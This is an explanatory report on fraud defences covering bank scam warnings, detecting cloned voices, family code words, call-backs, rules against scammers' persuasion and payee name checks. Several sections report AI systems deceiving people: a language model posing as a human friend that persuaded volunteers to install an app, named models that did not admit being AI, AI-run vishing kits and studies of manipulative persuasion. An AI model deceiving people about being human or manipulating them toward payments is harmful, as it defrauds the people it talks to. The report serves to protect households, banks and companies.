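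False alarms are another difficulty. The team's best model classified 98% of conversation excerpts correctly but wrongly flagged about 2% of the genuine ones, which imitated police officers summoning someone. At that rate, if one call in 50 were a scam, about half of all alarms would be false. Ordinary calls should cause fewer mistakes than police summonses. Three commercial chatbot models without special training, all now old, flagged nearly half of the genuine excerpts on average. A much smaller trained model, which might run on a phone without sending the conversation elsewhere, still classified 94% correctly.

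How early the software can warn depends on the scam. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (Lee, Sul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,130 synthetic Chinese scam calls. Each time the scammer spoke, a model estimated whether the scammer would ask for information or money within the next few turns. The best model overall combined the words of the call with a record of the scammer's tactics so far, such as building trust or applying pressure.

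In the slow scams, where the caller asked for personal information before money, the combined model gave a warning at least one turn before the demand for money in 30 of 40 calls (75%). One call began with a fake customer-service agent offering a coupon for installing an app. The model's estimate that a payment demand was near rose from 0.30 to 0.99 within three turns, reaching 0.99 two turns before the agent asked for money. A model that used only the words warned early in 28 calls (70%), so adding the record of tactics helped only slightly.

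An abrupt demand gives a model less evidence to use. In another example, a caller claimed that a gang was holding the victim's son abroad and demanded a million yuan at once. The combined model's estimate was only 0.04 when the caller told the victim to transfer the money, and it rose to 0.93 one turn later. A model that used only the words reacted sooner, with an estimate of 0.66. This is a single miss, and the combined model gave an early warning in 89% of the 27 calls in which the caller demanded money without first asking for information. But an "early" warning can come just one sentence before the demand, which may not give a frightened parent enough time.

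The benchmark contained no genuine calls. Lee and colleagues set the alarm to go off wrongly in at most 10% of calls, but they measured this on scams that never reached the harm in question. If the same rate applied to genuine calls, someone who took five calls a day would get a false scam warning about every other day, and would probably soon ignore the warnings.

### What to choose

A bank should interrupt only payments that look risky in its own data, and make the buttons to cancel, postpone or call the bank as prominent as the one to continue. It should warn about coaching whatever purpose the customer selects for the payment, and change the look of the screen from time to time. Showing the name check and the fraud warning in the same app may also help. In an unfinished Open Banking experiment, 26% of people paid a scammer when the two appeared in separate apps, compared with 20% when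 both appeared in the bank's app. For very large or unusual payments, a bank should not rely on warnings, because the customers in most danger are the least likely to believe them.

Households can treat any scam alert as an instruction to hang up and call back, without debating it with the caller. They can also make it a rule to end the call if anyone tells them how to answer their bank's questions, since genuine callers have no reason to do that. Software that listens to calls is worth switching on if it runs on the phone itself and rarely interrupts genuine calls, but its alerts are difficult to notice with the phone against your ear.

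Warnings are failing if customers continue within a second or two, or if confirmed victims chose a false payment purpose. A rise in abandoned payments is weak evidence that warnings work if scam losses don't fall. It is more useful to compare how many customers pay a scammer after seeing a warning with how many do so in a randomly chosen group shown a different version.

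## Checking who is calling when a voice can be cloned

Warnings do little for people who are sure the caller is genuine, so it matters how people decide whether a caller is genuine. Most people identify relatives, friends and colleagues by voice. Hardly anyone teaches "trust a voice you know" as a protective rule, because people follow it without thinking, and until recently it worked well.

Scammers can now clone a voice from a short recording. StaySafeOnline, a campaign site of the American non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance, puts the length needed at 15 seconds of audio or video, or less. *Whose voice is it anyway?* (2026), from the Australian research centre ADM+S, puts it at under a minute, which a scammer can take from a social media video or a voice message. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Warn AI Can Clone Voices Within Minutes* (2025), researchers at the security company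 NCC Group have also cloned voices in real time, so a person can hold a live conversation while sounding like someone else.

### Whether people can hear a clone

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested the rule fairly directly. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans with a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. They then played pairs of short clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said it was the same person about 80% of the time. A typical listener gave that answer for only 11% of pairs in which two different people had similar voices, so listeners were not just agreeing to everything.

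Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. That is not accurate enough to act on. If half of the distress calls to a family were fake, a call would have a 65% chance of being fake when the voice sounded artificial and a 37% chance when it sounded real.

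Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* that listeners judged cloned voices to be human almost as often as real ones. Fifty British listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human. A second group of 50, who also heard generic AI voices that imitate nobody in particular, judged 70% of the clones, 72% of the real voices and 39% of the generic voices to be human. The test was hard because each voice spoke a single sentence and the researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings.

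These listeners were judging strangers' voices, and someone who has known a voice for 40 years may do better. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people heard clones and real recordings of their own voice and a friend's. They rated the clones lower than the recordings on trustworthiness and competence, or about the same, while 47 strangers tended to prefer the clones. People who know a voice therefore seem to notice when a clone is slightly off. But the study measured impressions, not detection, and a few sobbed words on a phone line give a listener less to go on than a clean recording.

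People have become more suspicious of voices without getting better at catching fakes. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, analysed an online game in which 1,768 people tried to tell real voices from fakes made by 138 voice systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as in a 2021 version of the game, but they recognised only 64.1% of the genuine voices, down from 72.7%. Fakes from commercial systems, which any scammer can buy, were the hardest to catch, at 61.3%. The players were volunteers who knew to expect fakes, so a person answering an ordinary call would probably notice fewer of them.

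Practice helps only a little. In the same game, accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% among people who had played more than 15, and levelled off after about 20 rounds even though players learned the right answer after each round. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief listening practice did not help people tell fake speech from real. Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* reports that warnings made listeners more cautious but no better at telling which voices were human.

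Hearing a scam script does not help people recognize an AI voice either. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people the opening 10 to 15 seconds of 16 scam calls, half in AI voices and half in human ones. They were right 37.5% of the time, worse than chance. Most listeners mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI.

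The exact figure means little because the AI voices were stock voices, not clones, and the human voices were two men reading scripts with the "uhs" and "ums" already written in, which may have made them sound artificial. But the reasons listeners gave are informative. Listeners relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, all of which the software reproduced, and they were often confident when they were wrong.

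### What a convincing voice adds to a scam

The largest study of AI scam calls suggests that the story matters more than the voice. Heiding and colleagues randomly assigned 4,100 US adults to hear a recording or read a transcript of one scam call. The voices came from six AI systems and human callers. The calls followed five scripts: a MasterCard call, a Gmail support call, a donation request, a police call involving a grandmother, and a sister in distress.

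Overall, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply. The figure was highest, at 36.1%, for the script in which a cloned voice posed as a sister in distress. The odds of compliance with that script were 5.3 times those for the MasterCard script, which implies a compliance rate of roughly 10% for MasterCard. The rate for the Gmail script was about as low. But persuasive appeals also worked without voice cloning. The figure was 32.6% for a human caller asking for a donation and 24.1% for a human caller telling the grandmother story.

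The participants also rated how persuasive, trustworthy and humanlike the caller was. Persuasiveness predicted compliance best, whether or not the listener believed the caller was human. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the same person gave both answers, and anyone willing to comply will probably rate the caller as persuasive. Still, detection could hardly have protected the participants, because they called most voices artificial. They labelled 70.3% of the AI voices as AI, but recognised real humans as human only 24% to 46% of the time, depending on the recording. People who often used AI did no better than people who never did.

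Participants in this study rated recordings with no money at stake, so they may have overstated or understated what they would do with a real caller. The compliance figures also include everyone who answered "unsure". Participants did not hear their own relatives' voices, so the study may understate how effective a clone of a relative can be. They also did not face the pressure of having to reply.

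Heiding and colleagues also calculated whether such calls would be profitable. A human caller on American wages would lose about $27 an hour. Three of the AI systems would also lose money, and the other three would earn $1 to $3 an hour. Building the system would take an engineer about 260 hours, which would cost $16,120 at $62 an hour. A program calling day and night would need 226 to 655 days to earn that back.

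Those payback times seem to assume one call at a time. A program that ran 100 calls at once, at the same profit per call, would recover the cost in two to seven days, if the criminal could find enough phone numbers, victims and mule accounts. AI also saves less compared with human callers outside the United States, where many scam operations pay far less than American wages and those that use trafficked workers pay almost nothing. AI may therefore matter most to criminals without such cheap labor.

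Some criminals may not need to build their own AI calling system. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) describes a kit called Balonx, which the security company Group-IB analysed. It combines commercial AI services to run a phone call in the voice of "Carolina", an invented bank employee. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), an AI system phoned volunteers, and some gave up sensitive details even after an explicit warning about this kind of call.

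The experiment closest to the family-distress scam is also the smallest. For *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends, cloned the voice of one person in each pair, and staged a scam call to the other that appeared to come from the first person's number. The known voice and number together were highly persuasive in getting people to do what the caller asked. Fourteen people are too few to estimate how often the scam would succeed, and they had agreed to take part in a study. But the test combined a familiar voice, a familiar number and a phone call, which none of the listening experiments did.

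### Using a code word

When asked how to stop such calls, those 14 people saw no immediate defence except a code word between relatives or friends. This shows that people like the idea, but it doesn't show that they would remember the word or ask for it when a child seemed to be crying on the line. Whether the word works probably depends on how a family sets it up and uses it.

The safe word should be one that a scammer could not guess from the family's online posts, which rules out pets, streets, schools and birthdays. Trend Micro's *AI Voice Cloning* (2026) advises relatives to agree on it out loud. Guarino's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* describes an editor at Scientific American who proposed a secret question and answer to her family. One relative immediately typed the answer into a group text, so they had to choose another. The family then swapped old jokes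 and memories as possible replacements, but some were poor choices because not everyone in the family knew them.

The family also has to agree who says the word. It is safest if the person who calls for help always says it and the person who receives the call never does. If a grandmother answers and a voice begs for money, she asks for the word and waits. She doesn't hint or say "you haven't said marmalade", because the scammer could then use the word in a call to her son. This also defeats a scammer who rings two relatives at once and tries to get one to reveal the word the other has just asked for.

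| What the caller does | Why it can work | What the family should do |
|---|---|---|
| Complains of a bad line, or cries over the question | The relative stops asking | Hang up and ring the person's own number |
| Hands the phone to a "lawyer" or "officer" | Nobody expects a stranger to know the word | Send nothing until someone has reached the relative, or the police station on an independent number |
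| Claims to have forgotten the word after an accident | It may be true | Give no hints and ask no easier question, but call back |
| Asks for the word "to make sure it's really you" | It sounds like the agreed procedure | Refuse, because the person who answers never says it |
| Rings another relative first and asks for a reminder | That relative hears no request for money and is off guard | Refuse, and remind people only in person |
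| Acts hurt: "How can you ask me that now?" | The relative feels guilty | Agree beforehand that asking is never an insult |

The main problem with using a code word on genuine calls is that a frightened relative may forget it, so a missing word does not prove a scam. If half of all distress calls were fake, relatives remembered the word four times out of five, and scammers never knew it, a caller without the word would be a scammer 83% of the time. A caller with the right word would always be genuine. If scammers had learned the word in one attempt out of ten, a caller who gave it would still be fake about 11% of the time. That is much better than judging by the voice, but a large payment still justifies a call-back.

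If a caller doesn't give the family's agreed word, the family should check who is calling rather than assume it is a scam. Otherwise, a relative with concussion who has forgotten the word could be refused help. Replacing the word with a quiz is also risky, because a real relative in shock may fail it.

The harder condition is that the person who answers remembers to ask for the word. If only half do, the word can stop at most half of the scams, however well the family chose it. StaySafeOnline's campaign page includes an AI voice that people can talk to, and warns that the voice may cry, yell or sound distressed. Talking to it is closer to a real call than reading a leaflet, and given the results of the Ugandan game, it is probably worth trying.

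### Calling back

Calling back works because scammers can easily fake the number on an incoming call, but it is much harder for them to take over a call that someone else makes to the right number. It also doesn't depend on recognizing a voice, having a shared secret or thinking quickly.

Phone networks have displayed callers' numbers since 1987. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) explains that each network has generally accepted whatever number the previous one passed on, so once the first network accepts a false number, the others carry it too. American carriers now use a system called STIR/SHAKEN, in which the carrier where the call begins adds a digital signature and states whether the caller is entitled to use the number. The signature shows other networks which carrier made that statement, but it does not prove that the number is the caller's, so the statement is only as reliable as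 the carrier's checks on its customers. A scam call may therefore display "Mum" or the bank's real number, which is how the calls in the staged study seemed to come from a friend.

A relative who gets a distress call can check it by hanging up and dialling the number already stored in their phone, rather than returning the last call or using a number the caller gave. Scammers usually explain why this won't work, for example by saying that the phone broke in the crash or the police took it. The relative then needs someone else to try, such as the supposed victim's partner, flatmate or employer. A list of three such numbers by the phone is more useful than advice to "verify", since a frightened person won't have a workplace number to hand. If the caller names a hospital or police station, staff on its public switchboard can usually confirm whether the place is real and whether the officer works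 there.

When calling a bank, the safest number is the one on the back of the card. Search results are riskier because criminals can place fake helplines in them. Using another phone is safer because the scammer may still be on the line or the victim may have installed a malicious app that reroutes outgoing calls. Anyone persuaded to install something during the conversation should assume that the device is compromised.

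Some banks now show in their app whether a member of staff is on the phone with the customer. This is a better sign than the number on the screen because the caller does not control the app. A customer who sees no call in the app can hang up without having to phone the bank and wait in a queue to check.

The notice has to show who called whom. Otherwise, a criminal could call the bank posing as the customer, wait for the bank to send a security notice to the customer's phone, and tell the customer on a second line that the notice proves the call is genuine. Notices that mean "we are calling you now" and "someone claiming to be you is calling us" need to look completely different. The notice is also useless if the victim accepts an excuse, such as that the fraud department's calls never appear in the app.

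Some customers have no app, or can't use it easily. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, cite research in which security warnings reached blind users as pop-ups without labels, so their screen readers had nothing useful to read aloud. They also describe the US Social Security Administration's move in early 2025 to end phone identity checks for many services, which left people to verify themselves online or travel to an office. The agency partly reversed the change after protests. An institution that introduces a check in its app should therefore keep a staffed phone number for these customers.

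Singapore plans to give official callers their own number prefix. It would be easy to remember and could replace a hard judgement with a simple rule that any "officer" calling from another number is a fake. This will work only if phone companies block every outside call that displays the prefix, since a scammer who got through with it would be more convincing than before. The prefix also can't cover scams that arrive by WhatsApp, and every agency that keeps calling from ordinary numbers will weaken the rule, just as exceptions weaken the "gov.sg" sender name for texts. The public can more safely use the prefix to reject calls that lack it than to trust calls that display it.

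### Payments inside a company

Companies have lost far more to a single fake voice than families have. The survey *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) lists a British energy subsidiary that lost $243,000 in 2019 to an imitation of its German chief executive's voice, and a $35 million fraud in 2020 in which criminals cloned a director's voice to deceive a bank in the United Arab Emirates.

*AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* also lists the best-known case, the loss of $25 million in 2024 by Arup, a British engineering company. A finance worker paid out the money after a video call with a deepfake, or AI-generated imitation, of the company's chief financial officer. The scammers faked the kind of call that many people would use to settle doubts about an email or a voice.

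Any check made during a contact the other side started has this weakness. Asking the chief financial officer to turn her head or wave a hand in front of her face may expose today's software, but like other rules for recognizing fakes, it will become less reliable as the software improves. The employee needed to leave the meeting and call the officer on the number in the company directory, because the criminals would then have had to control that phone as well. A rule about large payments to new accounts could have required such a call before any money left.

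To check a supplier's payment request, staff should ring a number that was on file before the request arrived. The number must not come from the email, invoice or meeting invitation that asks for the payment, because a criminal who has taken over the supplier's mailbox can also change the phone number in the signature. A criminal may also send a harmless message announcing a new phone number, then ask for a change of bank account a month later. Staff who rang the number on file would then reach the criminal. A company should therefore confirm a new phone number by ringing the old one, and treat a recent change of number as a warning sign.

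These calls cost little. If a company adds or changes 40 payees a month and each call takes five minutes, staff spend 40 hours a year on them. At $40 an hour that is $1,600, so the calls cover their cost if they prevent one loss as large as the British company's every 150 years.

Two-person approval means that one employee enters a payment and another must release it. It protects against a cloned voice only if the second person judges the request independently. If fake requests fool each employee one time in five and the two decide separately, both will approve one fake in 25. If the second employee copies the first one's decision half the time, both will approve about one in eight. Much of the protection disappears if the first employee tells the second that they have already spoken to the person making the request.

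The second employee should therefore make the call-back, using the number on file, without relying on the first employee's account of the conversation. A criminal who knows the procedure may invite both approvers to the same video meeting, and then neither counts as independent. The company also needs to apply the requirement to the day's total for each new payee. Otherwise a criminal can split a large sum into payments just under the limit, which is easier with software that drafts the invoices.

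Deference to authority is as much of a problem as the technology. An employee who believes the chief executive is waiting may feel that checking would be insulting. Executives can remove that pressure by announcing in advance that they will never ask anyone to skip a call-back, and that nobody will be punished for delaying a genuine payment. A request to skip the call-back is then evidence of fraud, just as a request for a one-time code is.

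### What to choose

Families should stop treating a familiar voice as proof of identity and not try to learn how clones sound. The first rule is to send nothing during a call about an emergency, and to ring the relative on a stored number. A code word also helps, particularly for relatives who travel or can't always answer the phone, as long as the family calls back when the word is missing. Neither check helps when the scammer is not imitating anyone the victim knows, as in the investment and romance scams that run by text for weeks.

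A bank should make it quick to check whether a call is really from the bank, through a clear notice in its app and a phone number that staff answer promptly. For every new or changed payee, a company should require the second approver to call back on a number already on file. For very large payments, the company can add a rule that no call, voice message or meeting counts as authorisation, whoever seems to be speaking.

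A family can easily test its code word by ringing a relative and asking for it. If the relative says it, the word no longer protects anyone. A bank's system is failing if customers who try to call back give up in the queue, or if scam victims report that they saw no notice of the call in the bank's app but carried on anyway. In a company, the warning signs are approvals that follow each other within seconds, call-back records without the number that staff dialled, and exceptions for executives. An employer can also stage a fake request from a senior manager and see whether anyone rings the manager before the payment reaches the final step.

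## Keeping to a rule through a long, adaptive conversation

A call-back or a code word works only if the victim uses it, and scammers spend much of the conversation persuading people not to. They describe the situation so that the rule seems not to apply, and rarely dispute the rule itself. They answer the obvious objection before the victim thinks of it, forbid the victim to talk to anyone who might object, and start with requests too small to seem risky.

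### A $50,000 withdrawal, step by step

On 31 October 2023 Charlotte Cowles, a financial advice columnist, put $50,000 in cash in a shoebox and passed it through a car window outside her home in Brooklyn. She told the story in New York magazine's *The Day I Put $50000 in a Shoe Box* (2024). McKenzie doubted it and spent almost a year checking it, as he describes in *Two Americas, one bank branch, and $50,000 cash*. He obtained a police report from the day of the handover that records the withdrawal at 3:10 pm and names the branch, the only one in Brooklyn that fits her description. Cowles is the source for what the callers said, although the magazine says it reviewed recordings and text messages.

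The table follows the order of events in Deseret News, with details from the other accounts.

| What happened | Rule it should have triggered | How the callers got round it |
|---|---|---|
| "Amazon" reported $8,000 of computers bought in her name | Check the account yourself | She checked and found nothing, so the caller said the order was on a business account opened in her name |
| The caller offered to transfer her to an investigator at the FTC | Hang up and call back | The transfer seemed like help for a victim of identity theft |
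| The "investigator" asked for her address, birthday and part of her Social Security number | Give no personal details to an unexpected caller | He said he was verifying her identity |
| He told her to talk to nobody | Tell someone you trust | He said everyone was a suspect and her messages were probably under surveillance |
| A "CIA agent" took over, and the FTC's number appeared on her phone | Don't trust the number on the screen | He said nobody can fake a government number |
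| He told her to withdraw cash | Never move money to keep it safe | He called it living expenses for the year in which her accounts might be frozen |
| The bank gave her a sheet about scams | Stop when someone warns you | He had told her that an identity thief in an earlier case worked at the bank |
| He told her to give the cash to an "undercover agent" | Never hand cash to a courier | He promised a Treasury check for the same amount and said her family was in danger |

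Cowles made the first check and got the right answer. The caller then invented a second account that she could not look up. A rule to check a caller's claims also needs to include ending the call when the check finds nothing.

The scammers told Cowles to keep quiet before anyone asked for money, and she deleted the texts she had just sent her husband. Her brother and her best friend are lawyers, but according to Mediaite's *‘Financial Advice’ Columnist Admits She Fell For Scam That Cost Her $50,000*, the "CIA agent" warned her that if she spoke to a lawyer, he could no longer help her and the authorities would raid her home.

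She also had plenty of time. In ABC7 New York's *Charlotte Cowles says she was convinced to hand over the large sum*, she says the calls lasted five hours, and nearly three hours passed between the withdrawal and the handover. That is longer than the one-hour pause British campaigners recommend, but a pause does little good if the scammer is still talking. Saul Kassin, a psychologist who studies coerced confessions, told Cowles that people who want compliance get it in small steps, each a little further from what the victim knows to be true.

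The bank's warning had little chance of working. Bank of America told Nguyen (2024), in *Someone is trying to scam you out of $50,000*, that staff suspected a scam when they gave Cowles the warning sheet, but Cowles told McKenzie that nobody asked her what the cash was for. Asking might not have helped, because the caller had forbidden her to say and was listening through the phone in her pocket. In a similar case in Boston, a caller told a 73-year-old teacher to "lie a little to the bank", according to AARP. When the teller asked whether she was acting willingly, she said yes.

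Hanging up isn't always enough. In another case from AARP, a woman ended a call about money laundering, then worried about her Amazon account and searched online for its fraud department. The number she found belonged to scammers, who repeated the accusation.

These cases all involve people who paid. Reporters rarely write about people who hung up in the first minute, so the cases show how rules fail but not how often they fail.

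### When the scammer is patient and familiar

The callers deceived Cowles in one afternoon, but criminals running a romance-investment scam befriend someone by text for weeks or months before steering them to a fake investment site. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around such operations in Southeast Asia. Low-level scammers made up 115 of them, most of whom were victims of human trafficking, and the rest included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

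The researchers call the stages hook, line and sinker. In the hook, workers send huge numbers of casual messages, such as a text that seems meant for someone else, and find out each person's job, family and investment experience. In the line, they message the victim daily and gradually mention their own success as investors. In the sinker, senior staff take over and move the victim to a platform that shows fake profits.

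The FTC's four warning signs, such as pressure to act at once, hardly apply during the first two stages. A rule about strangers no longer seems relevant either, because after six weeks of daily messages the scammer isn't a stranger to the victim.

Sensible precautions can even make the victim more confident:

- Someone who wonders whether the friend is after their money finds a person who seems to have plenty. One worker played a successful woman in the beauty industry, a job chosen partly because most men would ask few questions about it.
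- Someone who asks for a video call may get one, with a stand-in or a face-swapping program.
- Someone who tests the platform by withdrawing a small sum often receives real money.

Repeatedly expressing doubt early on works as a defence, because scam workers drop sceptics rather than spend so much labour building their trust. Software would weaken that protection, since keeping a conversation going with a sceptic would take little labour.

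### Whether software can do the talking

Most of the work in these scams is conversation. Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar handled the hook and line stages, which are scripted, text-based and therefore open to automation. That figure covers only this division, not the 145 interviewees or the whole industry. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. None reported that software ran the whole trust-building stage. Trafficked workers were still cheaper, and managers kept the final stage for their most skilled people.

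The researchers tested whether software could build the trust by itself. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was a language model posing as one. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training in scammers' methods. The staff and the model both followed an agenda drawn from scam playbooks. Of the 32 volunteers who started, 22 finished.

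On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46% (roughly ten people) did so for the language model and 18% (roughly four) for the human. Nobody asked for money, and no one was defrauded. Volunteers also reported more trust in the model, rating it 3.78 out of 5 against 3.31 for the human, according to Wired.

The gap in compliance is uncertain. It comes down to six people, and chance alone would produce a gap as large between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many volunteers agreed to both requests. The requests also differed, since the human recommended a puzzle game while the model asked people to try a productivity app that it said it had written, a request that a friend might find harder to refuse. The difference in trust is better evidence because every volunteer gave a full set of ratings. The models dated from early 2025, so current ones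 would probably do better, but professional scammers would probably also do better than university staff.

Asking the other person whether they are an AI doesn't help much. Only one volunteer realized without being told that a partner was an AI, although 20 of the 22 picked the right partner once they knew that one was a machine. When the model forgot a volunteer's name, the volunteer accepted its apology for being forgetful. In newer tests that Wired describes, Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted to being an AI. Claude Opus 5 admitted it when told that deceiving people was unethical, but not when asked directly. Three commercial moderation filters also failed to correctly identify any of 250 artificial romance-scam conversations, because friendly messages contain nothing suspicious.

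### How persuasive language models are

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran the largest direct comparison of AI and human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations. In text chats about British policy, AI shifted participants' opinions 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary people did, and 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, including four world champions. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did.

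Earlier research was less clear. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined previous studies and found almost no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people, though results varied with the model, the type of conversation and the subject. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) found that donation appeals written by AI raised only slightly more than human ones.

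Much of the AI's lead came from writing more and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. A scammer's chatbot posing as a friend has to write like a human too. The one in the WhatsApp experiment wrote 10 to 30 words at a time, with deliberate typos and delays. It therefore gave up much of the advantage seen in the political chats, but a program that argues as well as a trained debater, with every victim at once, is still a serious threat. A fake investment help desk that openly uses AI wouldn't have to shorten its replies or slow down.

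A chatbot can also persuade people without obvious pressure. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India either a chat with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or a set of information cards. In the finance task, the chat made people more willing to stake a bonus of about $1 on their chosen investment. A model told to use tactics such as fear and false urgency did no better on this measure than one told only to push a hidden goal without deceiving anyone. People who watch for pressure may therefore miss a conversation that is just as persuasive with little of it. But the stakes were tiny, and the study didn't compare the model with human persuaders.

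Simulated scams give a more reassuring result, with important limits. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight language models played scammer and victim against each other in 18,648 conversations in English and Chinese. The scammer succeeded in about 4% to 5% of them. The models playing victims mostly resisted by checking independently, delaying, or refusing to move to another channel, as conduct and pause rules recommend. The simulated scammers tried to move the conversation elsewhere in more than 80% of cases in both languages. Real scammers do the same when they shift a victim from a dating site to an encrypted app, so a request to switch channels is a useful warning sign even from someone friendly.

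The researchers warn against treating the success rate as a real-world estimate. A model playing a victim isn't lonely or frightened, and no conversation ran longer than ten turns. About 30% of the Chinese conversations and 41% of the English ones ended without a result, often at that limit, where a real scammer would have kept going.

### Whether conduct rules wear down too

Conduct rules should hold up better than recognition rules in a long, adaptive conversation, because they apply no matter how genuine the caller seems. A flat rule like "never move money to keep it safe" should leave the caller nothing to argue about.

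But the target still has to decide whether the rule covers the request, and the scammer supplies most of the facts for that decision. The "CIA agent" first asked Cowles how much cash her family would need for a year, which sounds like budgeting. He waited until she had the money to say that the government needed to secure it. By then she had accepted the story, lied by omission to her husband and emptied her savings account.

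An adaptive scammer can also try many arguments. If each one has a 2% chance of convincing someone that a rule doesn't apply, 98% of people still keep to the rule after one argument, but only 67% do after 20 and 36% after 50. The real figures will differ, since some people become more suspicious each time, but the example shows why ending the contact protects people better than refusing and staying on the line.

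Rules that need more interpretation therefore wear down more over a long conversation. "Never move money to keep it safe" applies only to payments made for that purpose, so a scammer can supply a different one. "Never hand cash to someone who comes to collect it" describes an act that anyone can see, but scammers can ask for a bank transfer or gold instead. Broader wording, such as "never withdraw a large sum in cash", would catch more scams but would also forbid withdrawing cash to pay a builder.

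Some victims may know that a rule applies but break it out of fear, because the caller has threatened them with arrest or told them their child is in danger. Better wording of the rule helps these people only if it persuades them that the threat is false.

On this evidence, long conversations weaken conduct rules, but less than they weaken recognition rules. From its first message, a fluent chatbot avoids the errors that people using recognition rules look for, but it still has to persuade a person to break a conduct rule. This is a judgement from cases and reasoning, as no experiment has measured how long people keep to a conduct rule while someone argues with them.

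### Wordings that answer the excuse in advance

Some rules name the argument a scammer is likely to make. The simplest example is "No exceptions, even if the police ask." An Ohio bank teller told Nguyen about a customer who said the police were on the phone and needed him to withdraw $3,000. The teller tried to dissuade him but gave in, and the customer came back the next day to say it was a scam. Military Consumer's advice on the fake Amazon call also addresses the scammer's argument. It says that no one legitimate will tell people to keep the matter secret, and it specifically mentions callers who claim to be from the government.

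| Usual rule | What the scammer says | Wording that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Never move money to keep it safe | "This is for your living expenses" | Never withdraw or send money on a caller's instructions, whatever the reason |
| Tell someone before you pay | "Your husband may be a suspect" | If anyone tells you to keep it secret, tell someone at once |
| Hang up and call back | "Hang up and we'll arrest you" | Hang up even if they threaten you, because real officers can wait |
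| Be careful with investment offers | "You know me by now" | Never invest through anyone you have not met in person, however long you have been talking |

The second wording is probably the strongest, because the scammer needs secrecy and demanding it reminds the victim to follow the rule. Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, similarly argues that defences should protect the victim's decision instead of trying to detect fakes, and proposes a routine called "Calm, Check, Confirm".

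Nobody appears to have tested any of these wordings against the ordinary version, or compared Ashraf's routine with any alternative. In a fairly simple trial, researchers could teach one randomly chosen group "never move money to keep it safe" and another the version that includes the excuse, then have a trained caller argue with both groups a few weeks later. They would also need to include genuine calls, since a rule without exceptions could lead people to ignore a real fraud alert.

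### What to choose

Households should base their most important rules on visible acts and include the excuse they are most likely to hear. They should agree on the investment rule before anyone has an online friend to defend, because after that the rule will sound like an accusation. In practice calls, the person playing the scammer should argue back, claim a special exemption and get annoyed. Employers can use a language model to run the same exercise with staff who release payments.

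A family can tell that a rule is failing if a relative explains why it doesn't apply to a particular friend or official, or starts deleting messages and taking calls in another room. Banks can learn more by asking confirmed victims whether they knew the rule they broke. If most had never heard of it, the bank needs to teach it better. If they knew it but thought their case was different, the bank needs to reword it. If they knew it applied but paid out of fear, rewording it probably won't be enough, and the bank needs a cooling-off period that the customer can't waive while the scammer is on the phone.

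## Checking the name on the receiving account

A scammer can talk a victim out of following any rule, but the money still has to go into an account in somebody's name. For years most banks sent transfers by account number alone and ignored the name the customer typed. A name check compares that name with the one on the receiving account. Britain and Australia call it Confirmation of Payee, and the EU calls it Verification of Payee.

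The name on the account comes from a bank's records, so a cloned voice or a chatbot can't change it. But the scammer can still influence the name the victim types.

### What happens between the banks

The payer enters a name, an account number and an amount. Before the payer approves the transfer, their bank sends the name and number to the receiving bank, usually through a company that connects the two. The receiving bank compares the name with its own customer records. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) lists the four possible answers:

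- **Match.** The name belongs to the account.
- **Close match.** The name is slightly different, for example because of a misspelling, and the payer sees the name the bank has on file.
- **No match.** The payer learns that the name is wrong but not whose account it is.
- **Verification not possible.** The receiving bank may not take part, or the system may be down.

Strategy&'s *IBAN-name check* (2023), written with the Austrian and German central banks and the Euro Banking Association, found that every existing name-checking service let the payer continue whatever the result. The money then goes to the account number the payer entered, even if the name doesn't match. Banco de España warns that the bank isn't responsible if the payer ignores a mismatch and the money goes to the wrong account. Intelligent Finance, a British bank, tells customers in *Helping you make safer payments* that it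 may be unable to recover such a payment. A "no match" result therefore doesn't stop the payment. It is a more specific warning than most, but people who are sure of what they are doing tend to ignore warnings.

### Four payments

A match means that the typed name belongs to the account, not that the account holder is honest. The check can therefore expose a scam only when the payer has learned the correct recipient's name from a source other than the scammer.

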